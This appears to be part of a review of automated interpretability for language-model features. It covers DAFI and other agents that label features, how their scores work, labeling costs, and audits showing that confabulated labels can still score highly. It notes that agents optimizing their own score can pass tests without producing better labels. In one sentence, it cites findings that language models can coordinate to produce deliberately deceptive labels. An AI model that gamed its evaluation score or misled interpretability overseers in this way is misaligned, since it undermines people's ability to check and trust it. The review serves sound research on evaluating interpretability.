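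In September, *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced DAFI, which extends the loop to a feature's effect on the model. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes three hypotheses for each feature: what activates it, what it makes the model say, and how the two are connected. For instance, a feature might be active on "cat" and promote "cute" and "lovely", so its function would be to turn mentions of cats into affectionate language. DeepSeek-V4-Pro revises the hypotheses until all three pass, for up to ten rounds.

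For the input hypothesis, the model writes sentences that should activate the feature and near misses that should not. If A is the share of the former that activate it and B is the share of near misses that don't, then

input score = 2AB / (A + B)

To pass, a label must score at least 0.8 on both A and B. Here is how three labels might do for a feature that is active on "stop" after a negative word, with five invented sentences of each kind.

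| Label | A | B | Input score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the word stop" | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| "the phrase don't stop" | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| "stop after a negative word" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Only one of the five sentences for the broad label has a negative word before "stop", so A is low. Three of the near misses for the narrow label contain "never stop" or "can't stop" and activate the feature, so B is low.

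For the output hypothesis, DAFI amplifies the feature in text that activates it and records how each token's logit changes. A judge model decides which tokens fit the hypothesis. The score is

output score = (increases that fit − decreases that fit) / (all increases)

Suppose the logits of "cute", "lovely" and "paw" rise by 4, 3 and 1, and the logit of "fierce" falls by 4. The hypothesis "affectionate words" scores 7/8, or 0.88. "Adjectives" also covers "fierce", so it scores (7 − 4)/8, or 0.38, which is below the required 0.5. Finally, the judge rates from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supports the proposed connection between input and output, and a rating of 4 or higher passes.

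DAFI uses these scores to choose which hypothesis to revise. One feature failed all three tests at first because its label mixed words for adding with words for supplements. After five rounds of revision, the label covered only adding or having been added, in several languages, and the feature passed all three tests. Across 250 features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, the share that passed all three rose from 8% to 80% after revision.

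On 100 of these features, DAFI's input score was 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE. Most of the gap came from the near misses, where DAFI got 91.2% right and SAGE 72.8%. On sentences that should activate the feature, DAFI got 91.6% right and SAGE 84.6%. DAFI's output score was 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for Gur-Arieh and colleagues' amplification method, which doesn't revise its labels.

Feedback may matter more for the input score than DAFI's particular design. Claude Code, a general coding agent, reached an input score of 94.0% on 25 features with the same language model and access to the same scores. It used about 18 times as many tokens as DAFI and had a lower output score, 54.8%.

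### Short contexts and reusable skills

DAFI can find activating examples without a large collection of text by inserting each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token. In one case, no token activated the feature when placed alone after the beginning-of-text marker. The agent then put "Despite" before each token, and 39 tokens activated the feature, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance". Because the first scan contained no activity, even a better explainer could not have found this pattern in it. On 100 features, labels that started from such scans reached an input score of 88.5%, slightly below the 91.4% for labels that started from Neuronpedia's examples.

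The agent also saves notes on successful revisions and turns them into general advice, which Liu and colleagues call skills. They tested the effect on 50 features not used to build the skills. After DAFI had worked through 120 other features, the share of the 50 that passed all three tests rose from 58% to 92%, and the average number of rounds fell from 4.0 to 2.4. Most of the gain in passes came from the first 20 features. The skills also helped on a different subject model, Qwen3-1.7B, where they raised the input score from 75.3% to 80.5% and the output score from 41.7% to 49.0%.

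### How often input and output meanings differ

Both the input and output hypotheses passed for 215 of the 250 Gemma features. Liu and colleagues judged that the input and output meanings differed for 70.7% of these 215 features. In 63.7%, the two meanings were still connected, as with a feature that is active on tourism and promotes places like Malibu and Kauai. The other 7.0% had no clear connection, as with a feature that was active on "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst".

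Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found differences for 59% of their features, so both studies suggest that differences are common. The share depends on how strictly "the same meaning" is defined, and in this study a shared topic did not count as the same meaning. When two researchers independently sorted 40 features into the three categories, they agreed on only 70% of them.

### Judging an agent by the score it optimizes

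An agent that revises a label until it passes a test may end up with one that passes but doesn't describe the feature any better. This happened during DAFI's development. The first output score rewarded a hypothesis for covering the ten most promoted tokens, so vague hypotheses that covered almost anything scored well. Liu and colleagues then added the penalty for suppressed tokens.

Repeated testing also gives a label more chances to pass by luck. DAFI keeps the best round and reports that round's scores. The published averages are consistent with five sentences of each kind. With that many, a label that has a 70% chance of being right on each sentence would pass the input test 28% of the time. If the agent kept the label and wrote new sentences each time, the chance of passing at least once in three rounds would be 63%. SAGE's labels were not selected this way by DAFI's score, so the 13-point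 gap between DAFI and SAGE is hard to interpret.

A label can get a perfect input score even if it leaves out the strongest trigger. In the vocabulary scan, one feature had an activation of 40.25 on "InThe" and 17.75 on the Italian "Nella". The agent's most specific hypothesis covered only Italian words such as "nel" and "nella", yet it scored 1.0 on both parts of the test. Near misses can show that a label is too narrow only if they happen to include the triggers it omits.

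Liu and colleagues checked the scores in two ways. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the hypotheses again without seeing the original scores, and agreed with the original pass decisions for 87.1% of output hypotheses and 80.4% of functional hypotheses. Two co-authors also rated the functional hypotheses for 40 features without seeing the automatic scores. Their ratings had correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with those scores, and they agreed with the pass decisions in 95.0% and 92.5% of cases.

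These checks make it unlikely that the output and functional results reflect only DeepSeek's preferences. They don't cover the input score, on which the comparison with SAGE is based. A judge can't inflate that score directly because it uses measured activations, but DeepSeek wrote both the labels and the test sentences. The improvement on the 50 held-out features doesn't answer the objection either, because the scoring rules stayed the same and the skills could include ways of satisfying them.

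*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that when agents' conclusions are compared with published human analyses, an agent may have memorized the analyses, and the human explanations may be subjective or incomplete. A more direct check would be to freeze each final label and test it once, on new sentences written by a different model and on ordinary text, with examples of both strong and weak activation. SAGE's smaller but fairly consistent gain in predictive accuracy suggests that some of the improvement would remain under this test.

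## What labeling costs per feature

A labeling budget covers running the subject model over a corpus, writing the labels, and scoring them. In most one-pass pipelines, scoring takes up most of the budget. Agents cost far more because they can use hundreds of thousands of tokens on a single feature.

Companies that run language models usually charge one price for each token a model reads and a higher price for each token it writes. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which proposes a structured language for labels, gives the cost of one label as

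cost = P_in × (T_prompt + T_feature) + P_out × T_out

P_in and P_out are the prices of input and output tokens. T_prompt is the number of tokens in the instructions and solved examples, T_feature is the number in the feature's own examples, and T_out is the number in the reply.

In July 2024, EleutherAI measured an average of 963 input and 30 output tokens per label. GPT-4o mini cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, so a million labels cost 963 × $0.15 + 30 × $0.60, or about $160. The same labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3,400. *Semantic Regexes* estimates that labeling one set of GPT-2 features would cost $65 with GPT-4o mini and $1,088 with GPT-4o, entirely because of the difference in price per token.

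### Running the subject model

The first step is cheap for a small model. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so running 10 million tokens through a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. A GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in half an hour, which costs about a dollar at 2024 rental prices. Encoding the activations from one layer with a 131,000-feature dictionary adds about 5% more operations.

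Rare features make this step more expensive. If a feature is active on one token in a billion, collecting 40 examples for labeling and 100 for testing takes about 140 billion tokens. On the same assumptions, processing them would cost about $12,500, and proportionally more for a larger subject model.

One pass over a corpus can supply activations for every layer. Liu and colleagues count 4.7 million tokens in the pass that produced Neuronpedia's examples for Gemma 2 2B. DAFI's first vocabulary scan uses 0.5 million tokens, and follow-up scans add an average of 0.08 million per feature. DAFI therefore uses 87% fewer tokens than the corpus pass for one feature, but 86% more for 100 features. The two methods use the same number of tokens at about 50 features.

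### Writing and scoring

Paulo and colleagues estimate that their pipeline can write a million labels for $200. This looks low for Llama 70B. Their scoring prices imply that the model cost about $0.34 per million tokens. At that price, the 40 examples of 32 tokens used for each label would alone cost $435 per million labels. But even several times their estimate would be small next to the cost of scoring.

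Testing each label on 100 passages, again with Llama 70B, costs $5,880 per million features for detection and $6,760 for fuzzing. Most of this pays for repeated text. The 100 passages contain only 3,200 tokens, but detection uses 17,000 input tokens because it sends five passages at a time and repeats the instructions and solved examples with each batch, which takes about 11,900 tokens. Some companies discount text that a model has recently processed. If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, detection would cost about 60% less. Larger batches would also save money, but they might make the scorer less accurate.

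Simulation costs more. Estimating all activations at once costs $36,000 per million features with Llama 70B, but it needs token probabilities that the companies behind the strongest closed models don't provide. The alternative, generating the estimates token by token, costs $187,000 with Llama 70B or $2.2 million with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Scoring also cost more than writing in an actual labeling run. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used Paulo and colleagues' pipeline with GPT-4.1 to label 540 features and test each label on 100 passages by detection and fuzzing. Writing the labels cost about $5 and scoring them about $45.

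Writing labels can cost more than scoring them when a pipeline writes many candidates. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Transluce labeled all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A fine-tuned GPT-4o mini wrote 25 candidates for each neuron's positive activations and 25 for its negative ones, and a small model trained for simulation picked the best of each. Writing used 50.8 billion input tokens and 595 million output tokens, and cost $15,951. Scoring by simulation took 2,891 GPU hours and cost $5,174. Writing therefore cost about three times as much as scoring, and the total was $0.046 per neuron.

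These figures exclude the cost of running the subject model over more than 10 billion tokens, which would add perhaps $800. Choi and colleagues estimate that simulating only the final labels with a specialized scorer would take 116 GPU hours, or about $210 at the rate they paid. That is $450 per million neurons, around one-eightieth of the price of simulation with Llama 70B, for a similar amount of test text. But they warn that a trained simulator may learn associations between labels and activations that make no sense to people.

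Fine-tuning the explainer also saved money, not counting the cost of training. Choi and colleagues estimate that ordinary GPT-4o mini would need 150 candidates to match the score the fine-tuned version reached with 50. Judging by the bill, the fine-tuned version cost twice as much per token, so it would reach that score for about a third less.

### Published prices

*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to write labels and GPT-5 mini to score them, at $0.0235 per feature. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among given answers instead of generating text. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, about an eighth of the price that Paulo and colleagues' figures imply for Llama 70B.

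The last column converts each published figure to a common unit.

| Date | Source | Work and model | Published figure | Per 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | EleutherAI | Whole pipeline, Llama 3.1 | $1,300 for 1.5 million | $0.87 |
| | | Whole pipeline, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $8,500 for 1.5 million | $5.67 |
| | | Earlier methods | About $200,000 for 1.5 million | $133 |
| October 2024 | Choi and colleagues | 50 candidates and simulation, fine-tuned models | $0.046 each | $46 |
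| 2025 | Paulo and colleagues | Writing only | $200 per million | $0.20 |
| | | Embedding, small model | $50 per 100,000 | $0.50 |
| | | Detection, Llama 70B | $588 per 100,000 | $5.88 |
| | | Fuzzing, Llama 70B | $676 per 100,000 | $6.76 |
| | | Simulation, all at once, Llama 70B | $3,600 per 100,000 | $36 |
| July 2025 | *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* | Writing, detection and fuzzing, GPT-4.1 | About $50 for 540 | $93 |
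| April 2026 | Chen and colleagues | Writing and scoring, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini | $0.0235 each | $23.50 |
| December 2026 | Chen | Detection, Jev | $58 per 100,000 | $0.58 |
| | | Simulation, Jev | $931 per 100,000 | $9.31 |

The prices don't all cover the same amount of work. EleutherAI's figures for Claude are $3,400 to write a million labels and $2,540 to test them on five passages each. At those rates, 1.5 million features would cost about $8,900, so the $8,500 estimate seems to include only five test passages per feature. EleutherAI's own experiments used 70 passages per test. Running one such test on all 1.5 million features with Claude would cost about $53,000.

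### The bill for 34 million features

At Paulo and colleagues' prices, the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, with about 34 million features, would cost the following.

| Work | Cost |
|---|---|
| Writing one label per feature | $6,800 |
| Embedding | $17,000 |
| Detection, Llama 70B | $200,000 |
| Fuzzing, Llama 70B | $230,000 |
| Simulation, all at once, Llama 70B | $1.2 million |
| Detection and fuzzing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $4.0 million |

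Scoring every label by detection and fuzzing with Llama 70B would cost about $430,000, or 63 times as much as writing the labels. If writing instead costs $435 per million, the ratio is 29. A cheaper way of writing labels would therefore barely change the total. Neuronpedia is trying a method that gives a feature's direction to a model trained to describe activations in words, and *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* describes this method as cheaper than the usual one.

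Cheaper scoring makes a much bigger difference. At Jev's price, detection scoring would cost about $20,000 instead of $200,000. The evidence on Jev's accuracy comes mainly from simulation. On ordinary text, its estimates for 49 features had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real activations when it had the right labels, and 0.01 when it had shuffled ones. This shows that Jev uses the labels, but not that it is as good at detection as Llama 70B.

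Fuzzing is also poor value for money if the test passages give away the answers. Chen examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 GPT-2 features and found that wrongly marked passages tended to have more marks than correctly marked ones. A rule that used the number of marks in the wrong passages, but not the label, reached an accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.84 for the language models that scored the labels. When Chen removed this clue, the average score from one of those models, a Llama, did not change, so that model probably wasn't relying on it. Giving both kinds of passage the same number of marks removes the problem.

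The full bill is too high in one respect, because it includes dead features, which have no activating examples to base a label on. Labeling only the 12 million live features would cost about $2,400, and scoring them would cost about $152,000.

Other errors push the cost up. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied dictionaries for a model of protein structure and compared an early estimate with the actual bill. The estimate understated output tokens by a factor of 2.2 because it was based on easily interpreted features, for which the judge model gave brief answers. For ambiguous features, the judge often wrote up to its length limit. A pilot run on randomly chosen features would avoid this mistake.

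### What agents cost

An agent uses tokens in every round of tests, and often uses more to reread its earlier work. *From Input to Output* gives token counts for DAFI, SAGE, Claude Code, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues' amplification method. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) gives them for InterpAgent, which revises each label over four rounds.

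| Method | Tokens per feature | Tokens for 34 million features |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification, one pass | 4,840 | 0.16 trillion |
| InterpAgent | 17,000 | 0.58 trillion |
| DAFI | 0.76 million | 26 trillion |
| SAGE | 0.80 million | 27 trillion |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 3.1 million | 105 trillion |
| Claude Code, unrestricted | 13.3 million | 452 trillion |

Even at $0.34 per million tokens, using DAFI on the whole dictionary would cost almost $9 million. Discounts for repeated text could reduce this considerably, because the agent rereads its whole context at each step and the token counts include that rereading.

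InterpAgent is much cheaper than DAFI. With GPT-4o mini, it costs $0.006 per feature, which is 34 times as much as a one-pass label. Labeling a dictionary of 34 million features would cost about $200,000. With the most expensive model considered, InterpAgent costs just under $0.13 per feature, or more than $4 million for the dictionary. No one has compared InterpAgent and DAFI on the same features, so the difference in token use doesn't show which is better value.

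Claude Code used a median of 8.7 million tokens per feature, but one feature took 52.9 million. When the token budget was limited, only two of the 25 features passed all of DAFI's tests, compared with 19 without the limit. The limit reduced total token use but raised the number of tokens per success from 17.5 million to 38.5 million.

Some of the extra work brings little benefit. Han and colleagues found that starting SAGE with 15 hypotheses instead of 10 raised its token use from 26,500 to 31,500 per turn, but predictive accuracy rose only from 0.664 to 0.667. Reusing lessons from earlier features is more promising. The notes DAFI had saved while labeling Gemma features cut its token use on Qwen3-1.7B by 14.5% and improved the labels.

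### Scoring a sample

Researchers can estimate the average quality of a dictionary's labels by scoring a random sample of them. Puri and colleagues tested 1,000 randomly chosen features from one layer of each model, and they list the scoring model among the parts of their framework that use the most compute. At Paulo and colleagues' prices, detection and fuzzing on 1,000 features cost about $13. If scores vary about as much as Paulo and colleagues' did, a sample of that size gives the average fuzzing score to within about 0.01, whether the dictionary has 16,000 features or 34 million.

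Checking a sample of labels doesn't show which of the unchecked labels are wrong. Even if all 1,000 labels in a sample were right, up to about 0.3% of the dictionary's labels could plausibly be wrong, or about 100,000 in a dictionary of 34 million.

Scoring in two stages covers every feature for less. Embedding scoring would cost $17,000 for the full dictionary, and using detection and fuzzing on the lowest-scoring fifth would add $86,000. This approach would miss bad labels that get good embedding scores, and there could be many, since embedding scores agree only weakly with human ratings.

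Filtering features before any labeling can save even more, but it may discard useful ones. In the protein study, judging 141 features cost $28.76 and found 17 interpretable ones. A filter cut the cost of judging to about $3 but kept only nine of the 17. The cost per interpretable feature fell from $1.69 to $0.33, excluding the cost of the two extra dictionaries that the filter required. A simpler filter, which needed only the original dictionary, would have kept 14 of the 17 while sending 25 features to the judge.

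### Labeling on demand

Someone studying a particular behavior can wait to see which features matter for it and label only those. Chen and colleagues did this with cross-layer transcoders, a type of sparse dictionary whose features can affect several later layers. A single prompt produced 4,188 to 5,190 feature activations, counting a feature once for each token it was active on. If every activation came from a different feature, labeling and scoring them all would cost about $98 to $122. Labeling and scoring only the features behind the 100 activations with the largest estimated effect on the model's answer would cost at most $2.35.

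Keeping fewer activations saves money but loses some of the model's performance. In one test, the models had to complete a sentence with the right person's name. Keeping 200 activations per prompt recovered on average 43% of Llama-3.2-1B's original performance and 55% of Gemma 2 2B's, though results varied widely between prompts. A selection method that accounted for features that mattered only in combination did about as well with 50 activations as simpler methods did with 75, which would cut the cost of labeling by a third.

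Labeling on demand suits research on a known behavior. It doesn't help with enumerative safety or with a search for features that nobody expected.

### More layers and new dictionaries

The price of labeling one dictionary can understate the cost of studying a whole model. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so one dictionary of 16,384 features per layer gives 425,984 features. Writing their labels would cost about $85 at Paulo and colleagues' price, and scoring them by detection and fuzzing would cost $5,400. For the nearly 17 million features in the larger Llama Scope dictionaries, writing the labels would cost about $3,400 and scoring them about $215,000.

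Training a new dictionary usually means paying for new labels, because the old ones can't simply be copied over. Puri and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that dictionaries trained on the same data learn different features. A team comparing five designs across all 26 layers would have 130 dictionaries and pay about $27,000 to score every feature. Scoring 1,000 features from each would cost about $1,600.

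## Labels that sound right and are wrong

A confabulated label reads well but does not match what the feature responds to or does. Explainers write such labels partly because they are asked for a pattern whether or not one exists. Paulo and colleagues prompt the explainer to briefly summarize the pattern in a set of excerpts and to ignore uninformative ones. If the excerpts have nothing important in common, the explainer can still comply by describing whatever some of them happen to share.

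Passages chosen at random nearly always have something in common. Suppose an explainer could detect 1,000 traits of a passage, such as a mention of money or a verb in the past tense, and each trait independently appears in a fifth of all passages. The chance that at least six of ten random passages share a particular trait is only 0.6%, but with 1,000 possible traits, about six will be shared this widely by chance.

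A reader who sees only the finished label has little reason to doubt it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) calls an explanation plausible if it fits human reasoning, and faithful if it accurately represents the model's own reasoning. The paper discusses models that explain their own answers, and argues that convincing but unfaithful explanations invite misplaced trust. Feature labels can invite the same trust, since language models write fluent English whether or not they have found a pattern.

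### One neuron, three meanings

People also find patterns that don't hold up. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an earlier language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They took neurons from its final layer and read the ten sentences that most activated each one.

Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Each set suggested a clear label, but the three labels were all different. Across four collections of text, the team found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

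To see how easily such patterns appear, two annotators examined each of 87 sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some the top sentences for a random direction, and some were random draws. The annotators did not know which sets were random draws.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
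| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in a direction's top examples is poor evidence that the model uses that direction to represent anything. At least one annotator also found a pattern in about half of the random draws.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, each collection covers a narrow slice of English and occupies its own region of BERT's space. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbors that share a topic. Suppose Quora's song questions lie at (3, 1) and its math questions at (1, 3), while Wikipedia's battles lie at (2, −2) and its census figures at (0, −1). A neuron that measures the first coordinate will have songs as its top Quora examples and battles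 as its top Wikipedia examples, although it represents neither. The third cause is human error. The six annotators differed in how many patterns they reported, from 0.56 to 1.6 per set.

Some directions in BERT do have a stable meaning. Within a single collection, common tokens became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose in 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs. This held across all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce.

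Sparse dictionary features should be less prone to this illusion because they tend to respond to fewer unrelated things. But an explainer that is given only the strongest examples from one corpus can make the same mistake as the annotators. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the scores of dictionary features also change a lot between corpora.

### An audit of GPT-4's best labels

Huang and colleagues tested whether labels with high scores are correct. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8.

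To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and write a sentence around each, then checked whether the neuron was active on those words. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the label. They also checked the test sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the bad or ambiguous ones.

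Average precision was 0.64, so the neurons were inactive on about a third of the text their labels covered. Average recall was 0.50, so the labels missed half of the text that activated the neurons. The table shows some of the errors.

| Label | Active, as expected | Inactive, though the label fits | Active, though the label doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "every Wednesday evening" | "Thursday is usually reserved" | "Philadelphia is where the Declaration" |
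| Four-digit years | "in Cuba in 1959" | "re-entry in 2003" | "revamp the website" |
| Color-related words | "shades of violet and pink" | "shades of magenta" | "opened her own bakery" |
| Reflexive pronouns | "They blamed themselves" | "She prepared herself" | "gave the doorknob a twist" |

Each of these labels describes something that does activate the neuron, so a person who tried one or two obvious examples might well accept it. The test counted any activation above zero, while GPT-4 had seen only each neuron's strongest examples. This mismatch makes the test of recall somewhat harsh, but it doesn't explain the poor precision.

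The simulation scores did not predict these errors. Their correlation with F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, was −0.1. Every label in the sample had scored at least 0.8, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation. Still, labels that scored 0.95 were no more reliable than labels that scored 0.8.

### How a half-wrong label gets a perfect score

Huang and colleagues explain the mismatch with a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If half of the text written to fit the label contains "2000" and half contains "2001", precision is 0.5. In OpenAI's simulation test, the five strongest excerpts contain "2000", which the label predicts correctly. The error matters only if "2001" appears in the test. If a share p of all excerpts contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

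1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If "2001" appears in one excerpt in a thousand, a scorer that applied the label exactly would give it a perfect score more than 99% of the time.

The argument holds only if the top excerpts don't mention 2001 either, which is less certain because text about one year often mentions the next. But a single mention would lower the score only slightly. Suppose the 640 test tokens include "2000" five times and "2001" once, and the scorer predicts the same high activation for all six. The real activation is high on the five "2000" tokens and zero everywhere else. The correlation is then 0.91, so the label would still score among the best.

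### Testing the labels by intervention

The audit's second part tested whether the labels identify neurons that affect what GPT-2 XL writes, by copying activations from one run of the model into another. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If certain neurons represent the year, copying their activations from that run into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001.

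Huang and colleagues applied this to numbers, verbs, locations and expressions of time, which together cover about 80,000 of GPT-4's labels. The tasks included converting units, choosing a verb's tense and naming capitals. For each concept, they ranked neurons in three ways: at random, by how well GPT-4's labels matched the concept and how well those labels scored, and by how closely the neurons' activations followed words for the concept. They then intervened on growing shares of the neurons in each ranking.

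Choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing at random, except for numbers, where labels did somewhat better. Choosing by activations worked far better than either. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations followed the words most closely accounted for 80% of the causal effect, so some neurons did matter, but they could not be reliably found from their labels. The team found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the answer as predicted, so this part of the audit provides no evidence that any individual label describes a cause of the model's behavior.

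### The same errors in sparse dictionaries

The audit covered labels that the first pipeline of its kind produced for neurons, many of which have no single meaning. Later work shows that dictionary features also get wrong labels. Even when GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the labels, most of the texts that He and colleagues generated from them did not activate the feature strongly enough to count as successes. Success rates in individual layers ranged from 19% to 56%.

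One feature of Llama 3.1 8B is active on the word "Hates" in film titles. GPT-5 labeled it as third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in "-s". The label fits "Hates", but the feature's activation was zero on a test sentence with three other such verbs ("checks", "signs" and "sends"). On a sentence listing invented films such as "She Hates Paris", its activation reached 12.4, about four times the highest in Neuronpedia's stored examples.

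Neuronpedia's label for the Dart feature, about web development or programming instructions, has the same problem. It sounds reasonable next to the examples because Dart code is programming. In both cases, the explainer's category included the examples but was much broader than what the feature responds to.

Adding detail to a label doesn't necessarily correct it. While training their own explainer, He et al. recorded its labels for a feature that responds to HTML tags for superscript. The first label was "HTML tags and their attributes", and the second specified the opening tag for a table footnote. None of the texts written from either label activated the feature, though readers may trust the second more because it is specific. Only the third label, which named superscript tags, worked.

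Broad labels also make different features look alike. Neuronpedia labeled one feature as technical terms related to web development and design, and another, with a very different direction, as technical terms related to databases and software development. He and colleagues measured such collisions among 2,000 features from one layer of Llama. Their measure was 15.9% for the default labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for those from their trained explainer.

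Completely invented labels are probably less common than these partial errors. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 labels by hand and found only two that were simply wrong, although with so small a sample the true rate could be from under 1% to about 14%.

### Good scores from networks that have learned nothing

A pipeline that can find convincing patterns almost anywhere should also find them in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each model and on several randomized versions of it. One version was the model before any training. Two others replaced the trained weights with random values of the same mean and variance, one throughout the model and the other everywhere except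 in the vectors that represent tokens. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's vector, so its activations had no consistent relation to the text.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features per SAE and scored them by fuzzing. Scores are areas under the curve, where 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. For the smallest models, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained ones.

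The paper also gives details for a few randomly sampled features of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The next table shows averages over ten of these features for each version, two from each of five layers in the first half of the network. Entropy measures how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens, and is zero if only one token activates it.

| Version | Mean fuzzing score | Mean entropy |
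|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Random weights, original token vectors | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Control with noise | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Ten features are too few to measure the gap between the first two rows precisely, but both rows are far above the control. The individual labels are more informative. The table shortens them, and its second column describes the five examples published for each feature, though the explainer may have seen others.

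| Version | What activates the feature | Label | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | "Kre" in names such as Kreep and Kreiger | Prefixes or words starting with "Re" | 0.96 |
| Random | "hand", mostly in "on the other hand" | Body parts or objects held in the hand | 0.92 |
| Random | Words such as "undaunted" and "headhunted" | The token "ol" as part of various words | 0.93 |
| Random | The word "record" | The word "record", for a document or achievement | 0.97 |
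| Control | No consistent token | Various words, with no prominent pattern | 0.50 |

Three of these labels are wrong or misleading and still score above 0.9, so a high score does not guarantee that a label is right. The scorer only had to tell correct marks from incorrect ones, and a mark on "hand" fits a label about hands whatever the phrase means. The label for "record" is accurate, but even an accurate label does not show that the network has learned anything. A random network still gives each token a consistent vector, so an SAE can find features for single words, and an explainer can describe them correctly.

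Entropy, unlike fuzzing, distinguished the trained model from the randomized ones. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of them still had high scores. In the randomized models, features in later layers still responded to only one or a few tokens, and those that responded to more usually had worse scores. Bricken and colleagues' experiment with shuffled weights had suggested a similar difference.

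A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarizes replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers, who reportedly considered the results valid but thought that the labeling pipeline partly explained them. The commenter was not surprised that SAEs would learn features of the data instead of the model. Earlier work on chess had found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues respond that meaningful concepts in language, unlike in chess, tend to be rare and so easier for an SAE to find. They claim only that average label scores cannot show that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

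### Random parts inside the dictionary

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model but randomized the dictionary. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting value during training. GPT-4o mini wrote and tested labels for 200 features from each Gemma 2 2B dictionary. The average detection score was 0.88 for this version and 0.90 for a normal sparse autoencoder.

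The restriction still let training change each direction substantially, because it allowed a cosine similarity as low as 0.8, which is an angle of 37 degrees. Training could also freely change the encoder, which decides when a feature is active. A stricter test for labels fixes the encoder's weights at random values and trains only the thresholds and the decoder. In that test, about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Random directions can therefore have describable top examples, as in BERT, but this is much more common in a dictionary with a trained encoder. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment against SAEs.

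### When one model writes and grades

In both of these studies, the same model wrote the labels and scored them. If it tends to interpret "hand" as a body part, it will make that mistake as the explainer and accept it as the scorer. A vague label could also score well because two copies of a model may interpret "words that add emphasis" in the same way, even though a person would apply it differently. Kim and colleagues warn that even agreement among several explainers may reflect shared biases, and cite findings that language models can coordinate to produce deliberately deceptive labels.

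Researchers could measure this bias by having two unrelated models score both their own labels and each other's. Suppose model A gives its own labels 0.80 and B's labels 0.75, while B gives its own 0.79 and A's 0.74. Each model then scores its own labels 0.05 higher than the other's. That difference would be larger than the gap in scores between many explainers.

Checking a label against the feature's real activations is a better safeguard than getting a second opinion on it. However, a language model usually writes the test sentences, and it may write only ones that fit its own interpretation of the label.

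### Checks that expose a wrong label

The most useful check for an individual label is to run new text through the subject model, including text chosen to make the label fail. The sentence that activated the "Hates" feature contained both that word and film titles, so we can't tell from it which of them matters. "She Loves Paris" as a film title would test the setting, and "she hates Paris" in ordinary prose would test the word. "SHE HATES PARIS" on a protest sign would help show whether capital letters matter. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets because a second corpus may contain counterexamples that nobody would think to write.

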